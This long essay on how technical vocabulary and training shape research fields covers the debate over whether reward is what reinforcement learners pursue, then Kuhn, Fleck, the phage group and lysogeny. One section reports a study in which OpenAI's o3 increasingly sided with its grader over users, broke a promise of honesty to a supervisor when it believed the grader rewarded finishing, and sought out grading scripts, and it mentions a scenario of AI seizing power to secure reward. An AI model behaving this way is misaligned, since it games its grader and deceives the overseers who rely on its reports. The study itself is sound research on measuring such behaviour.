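McDermott objected to naming code by its purpose in AI research, but in ordinary programming he called the practice liberating and enlightening. Everyone knows what it means to sort a list, so anyone can check whether a routine called "SORT" has done it. But researchers in 1976 were trying to write the first program that understood anything, and they had no agreed test of success.

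The essay also attacked two other habits. One, as Paine (2009) describes it in *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*, a blog post that borrows McDermott's title, was the belief that all would be well if only the parts of a program could communicate in ordinary language. The other was treating a list of the faults in version one as though it were version two. McDermott admitted to making all three mistakes himself, and ended by saying he had faith that people in other fields would turn out to have equally bad faults.

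Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, gives many later examples. An IBM executive announced that its Watson program could "read" all the world's health-care texts in seconds. Researchers named tests after the abilities they hoped to measure, such as the General Language Understanding Evaluation, and when programs beat the human scores, headlines reported that machines now understood language better than people did. Mitchell considers the defence that such words are only shorthand, since IBM's scientists knew that Watson did not read as people do. She replies that shorthand misleads the public and can unconsciously shape how experts think. The headlines support her point about the public, but her evidence about experts is weaker, because a quotation from a researcher shows how he talked but not what he inferred.

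### "Reward" in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions, a scoring process gives each result a number called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the system so that highly scored actions become more likely. Laboratories use versions of this to train language models. One of the simplest rules for the adjustment is

Δθ = αR∇log π(a|s)

Here s is the situation, a is the action the system took, and π(a|s) is the probability it had given to that action. θ stands for all the system's adjustable numbers, of which a language model has billions, and Δθ is the change the algorithm makes to them. R is the reward. The gradient, ∇log π(a|s), is the direction of change in θ that raises the logarithm of the action's probability fastest. The learning rate α is a small positive number that sets the size of the step. Practical versions add refinements, such as subtracting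 an average score from R.

Suppose a cleaning robot has a single adjustable number, θ, and when it sees a piece of rubbish, it picks it up with probability 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). At θ = 0 the probability is one half. The gradient for picking up is 1 minus the probability, so it is also one half. With α set to 1, if the robot picks up the rubbish and receives a reward of 1, θ rises to 0.5 and the probability rises to 62 per cent. A reward of −1 would instead lower the probability to 38 per cent, and a reward of 0 would leave it unchanged.

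This robot contains one number, which controls how often it picks things up. The algorithm uses the reward, R, to change that number from outside. R is not among the robot's inputs, and nothing in the robot could represent R, let alone want it. Yet a textbook could fairly describe the robot as an agent learning to maximise its reward.

A large network could represent it, and then several different systems would fit the same training. One robot might pick up rubbish whenever it sees some, out of something like habit. Another might aim for a clean room. A third might have worked out that somebody is scoring it, and do whatever it expects to score well. As long as the scorer checks properly, all three pick up the rubbish and get the same reward. The third would behave differently only when it could push the rubbish under a rug unseen. The update rule specifies how R changes the system, but not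 which of these systems the changes will produce.

In 2022 Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, based a widely discussed post, *Reward is not the optimization target*, on this. (He is not the Stephen Turner who criticised the idea of shared practices.) He described reward as chiselling grooves into a system's cognition. For example, rewarding a system for picking up rubbish strengthens whatever routines it used to recognise rubbish, look for it and put it away. The system does not learn from the reward how good a tidy room is. Turner suggested thinking of reward as a "cognition-updater". "Will the system want reward?" sounds as though the answer must be yes, because people want rewards, but the same question sounds wide open when it is worded as "Will the system want cognition-updates?"

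Alex Turner went further and predicted that deep reinforcement learning agents will not come to value their reward signal intrinsically and primarily. The update rule can't establish this either. If it is compatible with both a system that wants reward and one that doesn't, anyone who predicts either outcome needs a further argument about which routines training is likely to strengthen.

He limited the argument to methods in which the system does not plan by explicitly predicting its reward. Critics pointed to DeepMind's game-playing program AlphaZero, which searches ahead for moves with good predicted results, so its target score does affect its decisions. One critic thought the post had done harm because readers applied it far beyond its scope, and held that people and language models do optimise for reward.

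The participants also disagreed about whether anyone had made the original mistake. Alex Turner later wrote that in 2022 prominent people seemed to treat reward-seeking as true by the definition of reinforcement learning, and he named Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and influential writer on AI risk. A commenter thought fewer people were confused than Turner supposed. Part of the difficulty is that "reinforcement learning maximises reward" has two readings. It can mean that the training process searches for a system that scores highly, which is roughly true, or that the resulting system tries to score highly, which is the open question. When Turner objected to a slide by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, one reader thought Bengio had meant the training process, and the reply was that he had surely meant the trained system. Although they were all specialists, they could not tell from the wording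 which claim Bengio had made.

### "Agent", "inner goal" and the questions they produce

Yudkowsky had himself warned about suggestive names years earlier, in an essay Alex Turner admired. In 2024 Turner wrote that he had read the warning and made the same mistakes anyway. He quoted McDermott at length and listed terms he thought had distorted alignment research. He argued that "agent" implies a will, though people generally call a system an agent because they trained it with a reinforcement-learning method. "Optimal" implies the best possible, though often people know only that further training has stopped changing the system. He also listed "inner goal", "power-seeking" and even "training" and "learning". He granted that some of these terms are useful, but said they still distort people's thinking.

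The term "inner goal" comes closest to Kuhn's account, because researchers learn it as half of a contrast set. The outer objective is the score people use in training, and the inner goal is what the trained system ends up pursuing. Once a student has learned both terms, the obvious research question seems to be how to make the inner goal match the outer objective. That question assumes that the system will have a goal, probably a single one, and that this goal is the kind of thing that could match a scoring rule.

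Alex Turner had attacked this pair of terms before. *Inner and Outer Alignment Decompose One Hard Problem Into Two Extremely Hard* (2023), a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, sets out the strategy he was criticising. Researchers capture what they want in a scoring rule, train the AI on it, and then get the AI to care only about optimising it. He argued that each step contains a serious and unnecessary difficulty or an unnecessary assumption. A parent who wants an honest child doesn't write a formula for honesty and then try to make the child care only about the formula. Even people who think the strategy is sound can see from this that it is a choice, which is hard to see when thinking in those terms.

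### The replies

Many who answered the 2024 essay agreed with part of it. One wrote that the relevant researchers already know the terms are suggestive, and that the terms do little harm to anyone who has worked with the training process for long enough. Another gave the example of "expectation", which to a mathematician means a probability-weighted average and has nothing to do with anticipation. This reader proposed criticising arguments instead of words. If somebody reasons badly with a suggestive term, a critic can replace it with a neutral one and show where the argument fails.

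The defence works for "expectation" because a formula fixes everything that anyone needs the word to mean. It works only partly for "reward". The update rule defines what R does, and a researcher who has worked with it for years will stop thinking of R as a treat given to the system. But the rule doesn't settle whether a system will come to pursue R, and the everyday meaning of "reward" can still influence what a researcher assumes about that. A researcher's own report that the word doesn't sway her is weak evidence, since the chess players sincerely but wrongly believed that they were searching with an open mind.

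The commenters tried the replacement test on a real argument. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who studies risks from advanced AI, had argued that a system trained on human feedback might eventually seize power to secure its reward. Alex Turner thought she relied on the word "reward", and that without it she would have less reason to single out this goal from the many a system might acquire. A defender replied that she could substitute "thing that resulted in reinforcement" and the argument would still hold. Both seem partly right. With the longer phrase, the argument still describes something that could happen, but a reader has to ask which thing that is. The overseer's approval, the finished task and the number in the computer's memory all came before reinforcement, and none of them is now the obvious default.

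Alex Turner also held the much stronger view that much of the case for expecting accidents with AI comes down to word games. Several people who shared his dislike of the vocabulary rejected this, pointing out that showing the words are misleading doesn't show that the best arguments depend on them. Another commenter observed that people who expect AI to go well see "power-seeking" as a bias, while those who expect disaster see it as a helpful hint.

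A new name can mislead too. Alex Turner disliked a proposal to replace "optimal" with "converged" because it seemed to him to imply that training was bound to reach the best result. He conceded the point after someone replied that convergence in mathematics doesn't imply that the end point is the best or the only one. Another reader worried about replacing "agent" with "system trained by reinforcement learning". The longer phrase is exact, but it changes the question and can hide the fact that people who ask what an agent is don't yet know.

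Everyone in the exchange argued from experience, but an experiment would be fairly easy. Researchers could read the same argument worded with either "reward" or "cognition-updater", assigned at random, and rate how convincing they found it.

Technical terms are also useful because they are easier to remember than long descriptions. Alex Turner's substitute for "optimal" was "artifact equilibrated under policy update operations", and readers objected that nobody can hold several phrases of that length in mind and still follow an argument. One of them preferred to keep the short word and pair it with a concrete example. If somebody claims that unbounded optimisation leads to a takeover, a listener can ask for an example, such as an AI whose goal is to make as many left shoes as possible, and then say exactly which step she doubts. Shared terms also let strangers work together. If a researcher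 writes that she gave a reward of 1 for passing every test, another laboratory can score its own runs the same way, even if the two disagree about what reward is.

### Whether trained models pursue their grade

By 2026 researchers could test whether language models pursue their reward. As with the three robots, the difficulty is that a model that does what its users want behaves the same as one that does what its grader rewards, as long as the grader rewards what users want. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) distinguished the two by changing what the models believed about the grader.

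The team, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, generated thousands of fictional documents, such as style guides and meeting transcripts, that described what different parties prefer. In one version, the grader prefers list comprehensions, a compact Python syntax for building lists, while users prefer ordinary loops. In the other, the preferences are swapped. The researchers trained one copy of a model on each version, then gave both copies ordinary programming tasks. If both copies write code that matches the grader's stated preference, the model's beliefs about the grader are driving its behaviour. The documents give the two parties opposing preferences because, in earlier trials that described only one party's preference, the models inferred that everyone else shared it. To check the method, the team trained three models to please the grader, users and OpenAI's leadership respectively. On short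 Python tasks, the method correctly identified which party each model had been trained to please.

They then tested versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in its reinforcement learning, without safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions sided with the grader more than earlier ones. When the conflict in the documents was between other parties, choices differed much less between earlier and later versions. In another test, the model had promised a supervisor that it would be honest and could finish its task only by breaking that promise.

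| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke it, believing the grader rewards honesty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

Changing the belief roughly doubled the odds of a broken promise early in training and multiplied them by nearly 70 late in training. Both sets of documents pushed the early version below its original rate, probably because they mentioned honesty so often. The gap between the columns is therefore more informative than either number alone. The team also tested an open model, gpt-oss-120b, whose average shift towards the grader's preference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points after training that taught it to cheat on tests.

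Højmark and colleagues also collect evidence from other work. In 2025 Bronson Schoen and colleagues found that some o3 versions often looked for the grading script and read it. Anthropic reported in 2026 that its model Claude Fable 5 represents its grader internally, and that when researchers steered the model against this representation, its behaviour changed and its training reward fell. This is evidence about what happens inside the system, which the update rule does not specify.

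So people who took the word "reward" at face value made a prediction that has turned out partly right, at least for these models on these tasks. If they thought it followed from the definition, their reason was poor, since the update rule didn't imply it in 2022 and still doesn't. Højmark and colleagues give a better reason that doesn't depend on the word "reward". Working out what the grader scores highly helps in many different training tasks, so training has many chances to strengthen the habit.

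Alex Turner's distinction also still holds. Højmark and colleagues cite his point that a model can score highly without representing reward at all, and they count a model as reward-seeking only if its beliefs about the grader guide its behavior. Their definition deliberately covers both a model that values a high grade for its own sake and one that wants the grade to avoid modification. The results therefore don't show that any model values reward intrinsically and primarily, the claim Turner had denied.

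"Reward-seeking" is as suggestive as any term on Alex Turner's list, but it comes with a definition and a measurement, so people can disagree about it precisely. One researcher might think the late version of o3 cares about its grade, and another that it pursues the grade only to protect another goal. Both can accept the measured 87 and 9 per cent and argue about what the model would do once no grader could affect it.

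## How a research school settles which questions are worth asking

Researchers can have the vocabulary to ask a question and still agree that it isn't worth spending a career on. They usually reach this agreement informally, as supervisors suggest some projects over others and referees find some results uninteresting. After some years, nearly everyone in the group works on similar problems.

### Puzzles, moods and public trust

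Kuhn thought that a paradigm helps scientists choose problems that must have solutions if the paradigm is right. A problem's importance counts for little in this choice. He gave a cure for cancer and a lasting peace as examples of urgent problems that may not be puzzles, because they may have no solution. Scientists set other problems aside by calling them metaphysical, leaving them to another discipline, or judging them too difficult to be worth the time. Kuhn thought that mature sciences seem to advance so fast partly because their members attempt only problems they expect to solve.

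Fleck attributed the same narrowing to how members of a collective feel about one another and about outsiders. They treat those who share their style as normal and authoritative, and everyone else as more or less abnormal, so they mostly hear from people who agree with them. Laypeople make this worse. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they accept a specialist's opinion as a revelation, and when she later hears it back from them, she takes it for independent confirmation.

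Specialists also depend on the public for support. In collectives where the elite is stronger than the masses, such as most religions, Fleck thought the elite demands obedience and guards its doctrine. In science, where he considered the masses stronger, specialists have to earn trust by promising to serve the common good, and this influences what they study. He compared research under public pressure to windblown sand, which in sufficient quantity will always fill a hollow that a thrown stone may miss. Enough researchers with enough support will likewise eventually produce something usable, as they did with the Wassermann test, even if their theories are wrong.

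### What a collective does with contrary facts

Fleck listed several ways members of a collective deal with facts that contradict their style. They may find such a fact unthinkable, because the style is built into the meanings of their words, or they may fail to see it. If they see it, they may ignore it as unimportant, and once they can no longer ignore it, they try to show that it fits the style after all. Fleck added that people sometimes see evidence for their style that isn't there.

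One of Fleck's examples was the planet Mercury. The point of its orbit nearest the Sun moves forward by about 574 arcseconds a century (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree). In Newton's theory, the pull of the other planets accounts for about 531 of these, leaving 43 unexplained. Fleck said that physicists knew about the problem for decades without mentioning it to the general public, and described it precisely only when it had become evidence for Einstein's general theory of relativity.

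Astronomers were more open than this suggests. Urbain Le Verrier published the discrepancy in Mercury's orbit in 1859 and explained it away by proposing that an unseen planet, later named Vulcan, was pulling on Mercury. Within months a French country doctor reported seeing Vulcan cross the Sun, but the planet did not exist. Le Verrier had earlier used a similar discrepancy in the orbit of Uranus to predict the position of Neptune, and astronomers found it there in 1846. Explaining away a contrary fact led to a discovery in one case and a mistake in the other, and Fleck's list gives no way to tell beforehand which it will be.

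### How the phage group chose its problem

Kuhn gave the phage group, which studied phages, the viruses that infect bacteria, as an example of a small scientific community. In "Second Thoughts on Paradigms", he asked how an outsider could have identified the group before it became famous. He suggested finding out who went to the same summer institutes, received the same unpublished drafts and cited one another. He expected such communities to have about a hundred members or fewer.

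The group's leader, Max Delbrück, was a German theoretical physicist who came to the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) in 1937 to study the genetics of fruit flies. He found the papers on fruit flies forbidding and made little progress. Then he met Emory Ellis, a chemist who had isolated a phage, a virus that infects bacteria, from Los Angeles sewage. When Ellis put virus particles on a plate covered with bacteria, each particle made a hole in the bacteria about a millimetre wide by the next morning, so anyone could count the viruses by counting the holes. In a 1978 interview with Caltech, Delbrück recalled that this had seemed beyond his wildest dreams of doing simple experiments on "something like atoms in biology".

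He wanted to know how one particle could enter a bacterium and become about 200 particles half an hour later, because he hoped this would show how genes copy themselves. He left biochemistry aside because he thought biochemists could go on for ever tracing how cells turn one small molecule into another without learning how a gene makes another gene. He admitted that he had been glib and arrogant about this, and that he had never learned any biochemistry. Still, he could give a reason for narrowing the problem, so for him it was a choice, but a student who joined ten years later could have taken the same limits for granted.

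Outside support influenced the work much as Fleck would have expected. Ellis's fellowship was meant for cancer research, and after a year he had to leave phages and go back to tumours in mice. Later, a wealthy man who had shingles gave Caltech $100,000 to study animal viruses, which none of its biologists knew anything about. Delbrück suggested sending a member of his group, Renato Dulbecco, to tour other laboratories for ideas. Dulbecco came back planning to count animal viruses by the holes they make, although everyone else had told him it couldn't work, and Caltech soon had a strong animal virus group.

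The physicist Erwin Schrödinger's popular book *What Is Life?* (1944) brought in recruits. He based a central chapter on a 1935 paper that Delbrück had co-written, published in a journal that Delbrück said absolutely nobody read. *Max Ludwig Henning Delbrück*, a memoir from National Academies Press, and the interview describe how Delbrück then turned this interest into an organised field. James Watson, who later co-discovered the structure of DNA, said he had joined mainly because of the legendary figure of Delbrück in Schrödinger's book.

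### The agreement of 1944 and the summer course

Until 1944 most phage researchers worked with viruses and bacteria that they had isolated themselves. If two laboratories got different results, either might have made a mistake, or their viruses might have behaved differently. Delbrück therefore negotiated what the group called the phage treaty. The group's members agreed to concentrate on seven phages, T1 to T7, which all infect strain B of the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli*.

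The next summer Delbrück taught the first of 26 annual phage courses at Cold Spring Harbor, a laboratory on Long Island, New York. Applicants had to pass a test on elementary calculus, exponential functions, and multiplying and dividing large numbers. They needed the arithmetic for the experiments. A student who diluted a sample a million times, spread a tenth of a millilitre on a plate and counted 50 holes had to work out that the original sample held 500 million viruses per millilitre. Delbrück had earlier tried to teach a similar course to undergraduates at Vanderbilt University, but the few bacteriology students who signed up could not do such calculations.

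More than 400 people took the phage course. At least 30 of the roughly 130 who attended the first ten courses became recognised phage researchers or bacterial geneticists, though many of them were presumably interested before they applied. Delbrück believed the idea for the course had come from his collaborator Salvador Luria, who thought the field needed more people. Delbrück said that only a few students took up phage work, but that others could now understand its literature. In Fleck's terms, the course enlarged both the circle of specialists and the public that could follow their work.

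Watson remembered the atmosphere at Cold Spring Harbor in 1948 as never less than perfect and credited Delbrück. The memoir from National Academies Press compares the laboratory to Mecca and Delbrück's department at Caltech to the Vatican. It also quotes a recollection of seminars there in 1949, at which he insisted that results fit into "some form of pretty hypothesis". These descriptions come from admirers looking back on a success, so they are better evidence of affection than of conformity. Delbrück also enjoyed telling a story about misplaced trust. Everyone at a seminar said "Ah!" when Ellis passed around plates to show the holes that phages make, although Delbrück later found out that the light had been too poor for anyone to see them.

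### Why most researchers doubted lysogeny

Some bacteria seem to contain no active phages, the viruses that infect bacteria, yet they can pass on for many generations the ability to make phages that destroy other bacteria. The Belgian microbiologist Jules Bordet, who had co-invented the procedure behind the Wassermann test, named this ability lysogenic power in 1925, and biologists now call it lysogeny. The virus lies dormant in the bacterium, which copies the virus whenever the cell divides. Occasionally a dormant virus becomes active, multiplies and kills its host.

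*The Contributions – and Collapse – of Lamarckian Heredity in Pasteurian Molecular Biology* (Loison, Gayon and Burian, 2017) traces the long dispute over whether lysogeny existed. Sceptics could reasonably argue that ordinary phages had contaminated the culture, and it was technically difficult to show that both the bacteria and the liquid around them were free of active virus. In the 1930s Eugène and Elisabeth Wollman, at the Pasteur Institute in Paris, burst lysogenic bacteria with an enzyme and found no phages inside. They concluded that the virus must have a separate, non-infectious phase. The Germans deported both to Auschwitz in December 1943, and neither returned.

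Delbrück doubted that lysogeny was real, and work on the treaty's seven T phages was unlikely to change his mind. Phages like these generally multiply at once and kill their host, whereas a dormant virus makes no hole in a plate of bacteria. According to *Lysogenic Induction*, lysogenic bacteria are also immune to the virus they release, so a plate covered with them looks healthy, and researchers need a second, sensitive strain to detect the virus. Bertani (2004), in *Lysogeny at Mid-Twentieth Century*, concludes that the T phages "could not instruct us" about lysogeny. He thinks that shared materials help laboratories work together but that too much restriction delays some discoveries.

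Later evidence supports Bertani's view of the viruses, at least for T1. In 2019 researchers reported that T1 can lie dormant. Jobling (2021), in *Lysogeny of Escherichia coli by the Obligately Lytic Bacteriophage T1*, replied that the genome sequence of the bacteria supposedly carrying it contained no T1 DNA. He suspected contamination, as sceptics of lysogeny had before the war.

Disbelief in lysogeny was older and more widespread than Delbrück's group, so the phage treaty can't have created it. Loison and colleagues report that most microbiologists in the late 1940s denied lysogeny, and the doubts went back to the 1920s, long before the treaty. The treaty did make it unlikely that the group would correct the mistake through its own experiments.

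The doubt wasn't a hidden assumption either. In June 1948 Delbrück spoke about phages at a conference in Paris where Phyllis Rountree gave a paper on lysogeny. Among the responses to contrary facts that Fleck described, "unthinkable" fits this case badly and "explained away" fits better, though contamination was a sensible explanation until somebody ruled it out.

### Lwoff's experiments with single bacteria

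When André Lwoff, a microbiologist at the Pasteur Institute, took up the question in 1949, he first had to find out how lysogenic bacteria release viruses. Suppose a flask contains a thousand of these bacteria and 72 new viruses appear. One bacterium may have burst and released all 72, or 72 bacteria may have secreted one each and survived. The virus count would be the same either way, so Lwoff decided to watch single cells, as Eugène Wollman had recommended.

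He bought a device for handling objects under a microscope and chose an unusually large bacterium, *Bacillus megaterium*. With his assistant Antoinette Gutmann, he placed one lysogenic bacterium in a tiny drop of liquid. Each time it divided, they moved one of the two daughters to a new drop, and they continued for 19 generations while making sure that no free phages were present. The bacteria were still lysogenic at the end.

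A sceptic could have replied that phages had stuck to the first bacterium and passed to its descendants. But stuck phages don't multiply, so each division would share out a fixed supply. For every descendant in the nineteenth generation to have at least one, the first bacterium would have needed

2¹⁹ = 524,288

phages on its surface, which was impossible. The bacteria had to be inheriting something from which they could make phages.

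Lwoff and Gutmann also saw how the phages got out of the bacteria. Some bacteria died slowly, left a visible ghost behind and released no phages. Others vanished in less than a second, and afterwards the drop contained phages. In one set of experiments, the number released ranged from 9 to 178 and averaged about 72.

Neighbouring bacteria often burst together, so something in their surroundings seemed to trigger the bursting. Lwoff, Louis Siminovitch and Niels Kjeldgaard went back to large cultures and spent a month trying chemicals without success. Partly out of frustration, Lwoff then put a culture under an ultraviolet lamp. Almost all the bacteria burst, and each released many phages. Non-lysogenic bacteria did not burst under the same treatment, so the radiation alone was not destroying the cells. Lwoff and his colleagues published the result in 1950 and called the dormant form of the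 virus the probacteriophage, later shortened to prophage.

Lwoff's own framing came from his training on single-celled animals called ciliates, in which he had studied small bodies that arise only when an existing one divides. He wrote in 1950 that these bodies had been his model and guide for lysogenic bacteria. He used a solved problem to understand a new one, much as Bernoulli treated a leaking tank as a kind of pendulum. The model was only partly right, and by 1953 Lwoff had concluded that phage particles never divide and that a bacterium assembles each one from new material.

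He also said that he was uncomfortable with statistics and preferred studying individuals to studying populations. Delbrück's course tested applicants on handling large numbers, so it would have favoured people with the opposite taste. Phage researchers might still have studied single cells, but little in the course would have led them to try it with a dormant virus.

### How the phage group took in the results

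The phage group accepted lysogeny quickly. Soon after Lwoff's success, researchers found that *E. coli* K12, a strain that geneticists already used, carries a dormant phage called lambda, which ultraviolet light also activates. In 1951 Delbrück himself published work on it with Jean Weigle, a Swiss physicist who had joined his laboratory. Many American members of the group worked for a time at the Pasteur Institute. If their thought style had compelled them as absolutely as Fleck claimed such styles do, they would probably have resisted much longer.

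They changed their minds easily because the ultraviolet experiment produced a large effect that others could repeat and measure by counting phages, which they already knew how to do. The two laboratories also had personal ties. Élie Wollman, the son of Eugène and Elisabeth, worked under Lwoff and then went to Caltech to study with Delbrück.

Lwoff rejected the claim that Delbrück's disbelief in lysogeny was a main reason he took up the subject. In an autobiographical typescript of 1988, he gave other reasons: he had finished his research on single-celled animals, his colleague Jacques Monod had written about lysogeny in 1945, and the Paris conference had made him aware of its importance. Loison and colleagues still regard Delbrück's denial as part of the challenge that Lwoff took on. Lwoff was writing almost forty years later, so his account deserves some of the same caution as Wassermann's.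 But Eugène Wollman had tried to interest him in phages when Lwoff was about twenty, and Lwoff had discussed them in print five times before 1949, so a sudden reaction to Delbrück is unlikely.

Historians also disagree about which styles were in conflict. Loison and colleagues credit Ton van Helvoort with a convincing distinction between researchers who thought the agent that destroys bacteria came from outside the cell and those who thought the cell produced it. But for lysogeny in France, they prefer to distinguish those who explained heredity by the workings of the whole cell, such as Bordet, from those who explained it by particles, such as Eugène Wollman. The two distinctions divide researchers differently, because a particle could come from inside or outside the cell. Historians evidently have some freedom in deciding where one thought style ends and another begins, which makes Fleck's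 theory harder to test on cases like this.

### Questions that disappear

Kuhn thought that a science both loses and gains questions when its framework changes. Eighteenth-century chemists believed that metals contain a substance called phlogiston, which ores lack. This explained why metals are much more alike than the ores they come from. Antoine Lavoisier's chemistry explained burning far better, but it treated the metals as separate elements and gave no reason to expect them to be alike. Chemists largely stopped asking why metals are alike until twentieth-century physicists explained the likeness by the electrons that move freely through a metal.

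A question that a field has abandoned can also become respectable again. Many of Newton's contemporaries wanted to know what mechanism makes distant bodies attract each other. Newton never found one, and by the middle of the eighteenth century most physicists had accepted attraction as a basic property of matter. Kuhn pointed out that Einstein's explanation of gravity returned physics to a problem that Newton's successors had given up.

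French biologists' views on heredity also helped sustain worthwhile research on lysogeny. For decades they had been inclined to believe that organisms can inherit characteristics their ancestors acquired during life, a view associated with the naturalist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck that most biologists now reject. Lysogeny looked like a good example, because a bacterium catches a virus and its descendants inherit it. According to Loison and colleagues, this was one reason why researchers at the Pasteur Institute kept studying lysogeny while most microbiologists elsewhere dismissed it.

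Lwoff and his student François Jacob then removed the Lamarckian idea from the explanation. In his 1954 thesis, Jacob described a bacterium's acquisition "by infection of a hereditary character", which avoided the forbidden phrase "inheritance of acquired characters" while using nearly all its words. They had scientific grounds for caution, since in 1941 Lwoff and Alice Audureau had shown that an apparent case of bacteria adapting to a new food came from chance mutation and selection. Their caution was also political, because they did not want anyone to use their work to defend Trofim Lysenko, who was promoting the inheritance of acquired characteristics in the Soviet Union with Stalin's support. Lwoff returned to the question in 1990, when he was 88, in an article on ciliates with "an example of inheritance of an acquired character" in its title.

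### Is dogmatic training worth its cost?

Kuhn defended narrow training most directly in "The Function of Dogma in Scientific Research", a lecture published in 1963. He argued that science students learn an established way of solving problems without being invited or equipped to evaluate it, and that science benefits from this. Researchers who constantly argue about foundations never get as far as building the expensive equipment needed to measure to the sixth decimal place. Commitment also makes anomalies visible, because only someone who knows exactly what to expect can notice a small deviation. For example, Mercury's orbit precesses by about 574 arcseconds per century, and Newton's theory explains all but 43 of them. An astronomer who didn't rely on the theory could have measured the full 574 and had no reason to be troubled by the 43.

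In his 1959 talk on creativity, published as "The Essential Tension", Kuhn acknowledged that scientists must also be able to break with tradition, and that this is in tension with the need to work within it, in the same person or at least in the same community.

In "Normal Science and Its Dangers" (1970), his reply to Kuhn, the philosopher Karl Popper agreed that Kuhn's normal scientist exists but said he felt sorry for him, because his teachers had indoctrinated him. Popper thought such a person learns techniques without asking why they work, and that a large increase in their number would endanger science and even civilisation. He also doubted Kuhn's history, pointing out that theories of matter had competed since antiquity without any one of them dominating for long. He thought people live inside a framework only in a weak sense, since they can break out of it at any time if they try,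 though only into another, preferably roomier, one.

Popper agreed with Kuhn that scientists need some dogmatism, because a theory that its supporters drop at the first difficulty never shows what it can do. They disagreed about whether teachers should instil it. Popper wanted scientists to defend a theory while knowing that they might have to abandon it, but Kuhn doubted that many people could do detailed work with that attitude.

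The phage group's results support Kuhn's claim that commitment makes detailed work possible. Caltech's account of the 1969 Nobel Prize, which Delbrück shared with Luria and Alfred Hershey, links his first experiments with Ellis fairly directly to the double helix. In 1952 Hershey and Martha Chase used T2, one of the seven standard viruses, to show that a phage needs only its DNA to reproduce inside a bacterium. T2 can't lie dormant, but Lwoff then used their result to work out that a prophage, the dormant form of other phages, is the virus's genes attached to the bacterium's chromosome.

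Kuhn's claim about anomalies fits this case less well. Commitment to Newton's theory exposed the problem with Mercury's orbit because the theory predicted that orbit. The phage group's methods made no prediction about dormant viruses that experiments on T1 to T7 could contradict, so its members would have gone on getting good results however precisely they counted. They could have missed something important, since lambda became, according to *What has phage lambda ever done for us?*, one of two systems that revealed how cells switch genes on and off.

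Delbrück saw a related problem among phage researchers, who had often measured how many viruses or bacteria survive ultraviolet light. Careful researchers always kept the laboratory lighting the same, so they missed that visible light repairs much of the damage. Albert Kelner and Dulbecco discovered this in the late 1940s. Delbrück said they did so because they sometimes left their samples near a window and sometimes did not. He called this the principle of limited sloppiness. Someone too careless can't reproduce anything, but someone a little careless may notice a startling difference and trace it to the one thing that changed. Kelner was furious and insisted he had not been sloppy.

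Popper was right that scientists can leave a framework when they have a reason to, as Delbrück did within about a year. It is less clear that a more critical training would have led to the discovery sooner. A phage student who doubted everything she was taught would still have been counting holes made by T phages. She would have needed other bacteria and a reason to spend months watching them one at a time. Lwoff had such a reason because he had absorbed a different tradition through the Wollmans and his years studying ciliates.

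The case therefore supports having several schools with different narrow trainings more than it supports either man's advice about how to train one student. It is a single case, and people remember it because the neglected question turned out well. Nobody knows how many good questions were lost because researchers like the Wollmans died and no one like Lwoff took up their work. The outcome also depended on an experiment that could convince the other school in an afternoon. Researchers who work mainly by argument, as in conceptual alignment research, usually have no such experiment.

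## What happens when people trained in different framings argue

The phage researchers quickly gave up their doubts about lysogeny because Lwoff could make bacteria burst under a lamp. Groups without such an experiment have to rely on argument, and Fleck and Kuhn both thought that argument works badly between people with different training, an obstacle they called incommensurability. Mößner notes that Kuhn borrowed the word from mathematics as a metaphor.

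The side and the diagonal of a square are incommensurable because no unit of length fits into both a whole number of times. If one did, the diagonal divided by the side would be a fraction p/q in lowest terms. By Pythagoras's theorem p² = 2q², so p is even. Writing p as 2r gives q² = 2r², so q is even too, which contradicts the fraction being in lowest terms. The two lengths are still easy to compare, since the diagonal is between 1.414 and 1.415 times as long as the side. Similarly, two theories could lack a common measure even though people can tell which does better at a particular job.

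### Meanings, standards and perceptions

"Incommensurability" covers at least three obstacles, which people overcome in different ways. One concerns the meanings of words. Antoine Lavoisier included heat in his list of chemical elements, while for James Clerk Maxwell it was the motion of atoms. On Fleck's view, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they would not have contradicted each other if they had met, because they would have been talking about different things. Fleck's view seems too strong. In 1798 Count Rumford reported that he could keep water boiling with the friction from boring a cannon for as long as his horses kept turning the machine. Chemists who thought of heat as a substance could see that this result was a problem for their theory, whatever they meant by "heat".

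People trained in different framings can also disagree about which problems matter and which standards apply. Fleck thought that doctors who adopted the modern concept of syphilis learned a great deal but also lost details that their predecessors had valued more. The later doctors would not count this as a loss, because they considered the old questions unimportant. In 1962 Kuhn also applied "incommensurability" to methods, problems and standards, but he later restricted it to language and the consequences of learning one. The narrower theory is easier to defend, but it explains less about people who understand each other's words and still reject each other's evidence.

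The remaining obstacle is perceptual. In Mizrahi's collection, Lydia Patton imagines a scientist, Alessandra, who has learned that batteries work because of the fluid in them. She needs a battery for an experiment, looks past a stack of dry cells in the corner and says there are none. Patton's point is that Alessandra can change her way of working, but she can't use dry cells successfully without revising her old theory. A colleague could probably get her started by connecting a dry cell to a wire.

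### Why a foreign style looks arbitrary

Fleck noticed that people overlook the active elements of their own style and see little else in a foreign one, so the foreign one looks to them like "a free flight of fancy". His example of atomic weights shows how this could happen. Suppose a chemist who sets oxygen at 16 meets one who sets it at 100. She sees at once that 100 is an odd choice, and he may find her 16 just as odd. She also sees that their figures for hydrogen differ, but she may miss that they agree on the ratio of hydrogen to oxygen.

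These two can convert their figures by multiplying or dividing by 6.25. Doctors who define a disease differently have no such formula. They must work out case by case which of the other side's conclusions depend on its definition, which takes longer than attacking the definition. Fleck added that a collective often rejects the questions outsiders consider most important and works on problems they consider trivial. He thought the difficulty grows with the distance between collectives, and that neighbouring specialties differ only as dialects do.

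### Davidson's objection and Kuhn's reply

The American philosopher Donald Davidson attacked the whole idea in "On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme" (1974). If some people had a scheme of concepts so foreign that nobody else could translate anything they said, an outsider would have no reason to think they were speaking at all, let alone that they had a scheme. Any evidence that a noise expresses a belief is also some evidence about which belief it expresses.

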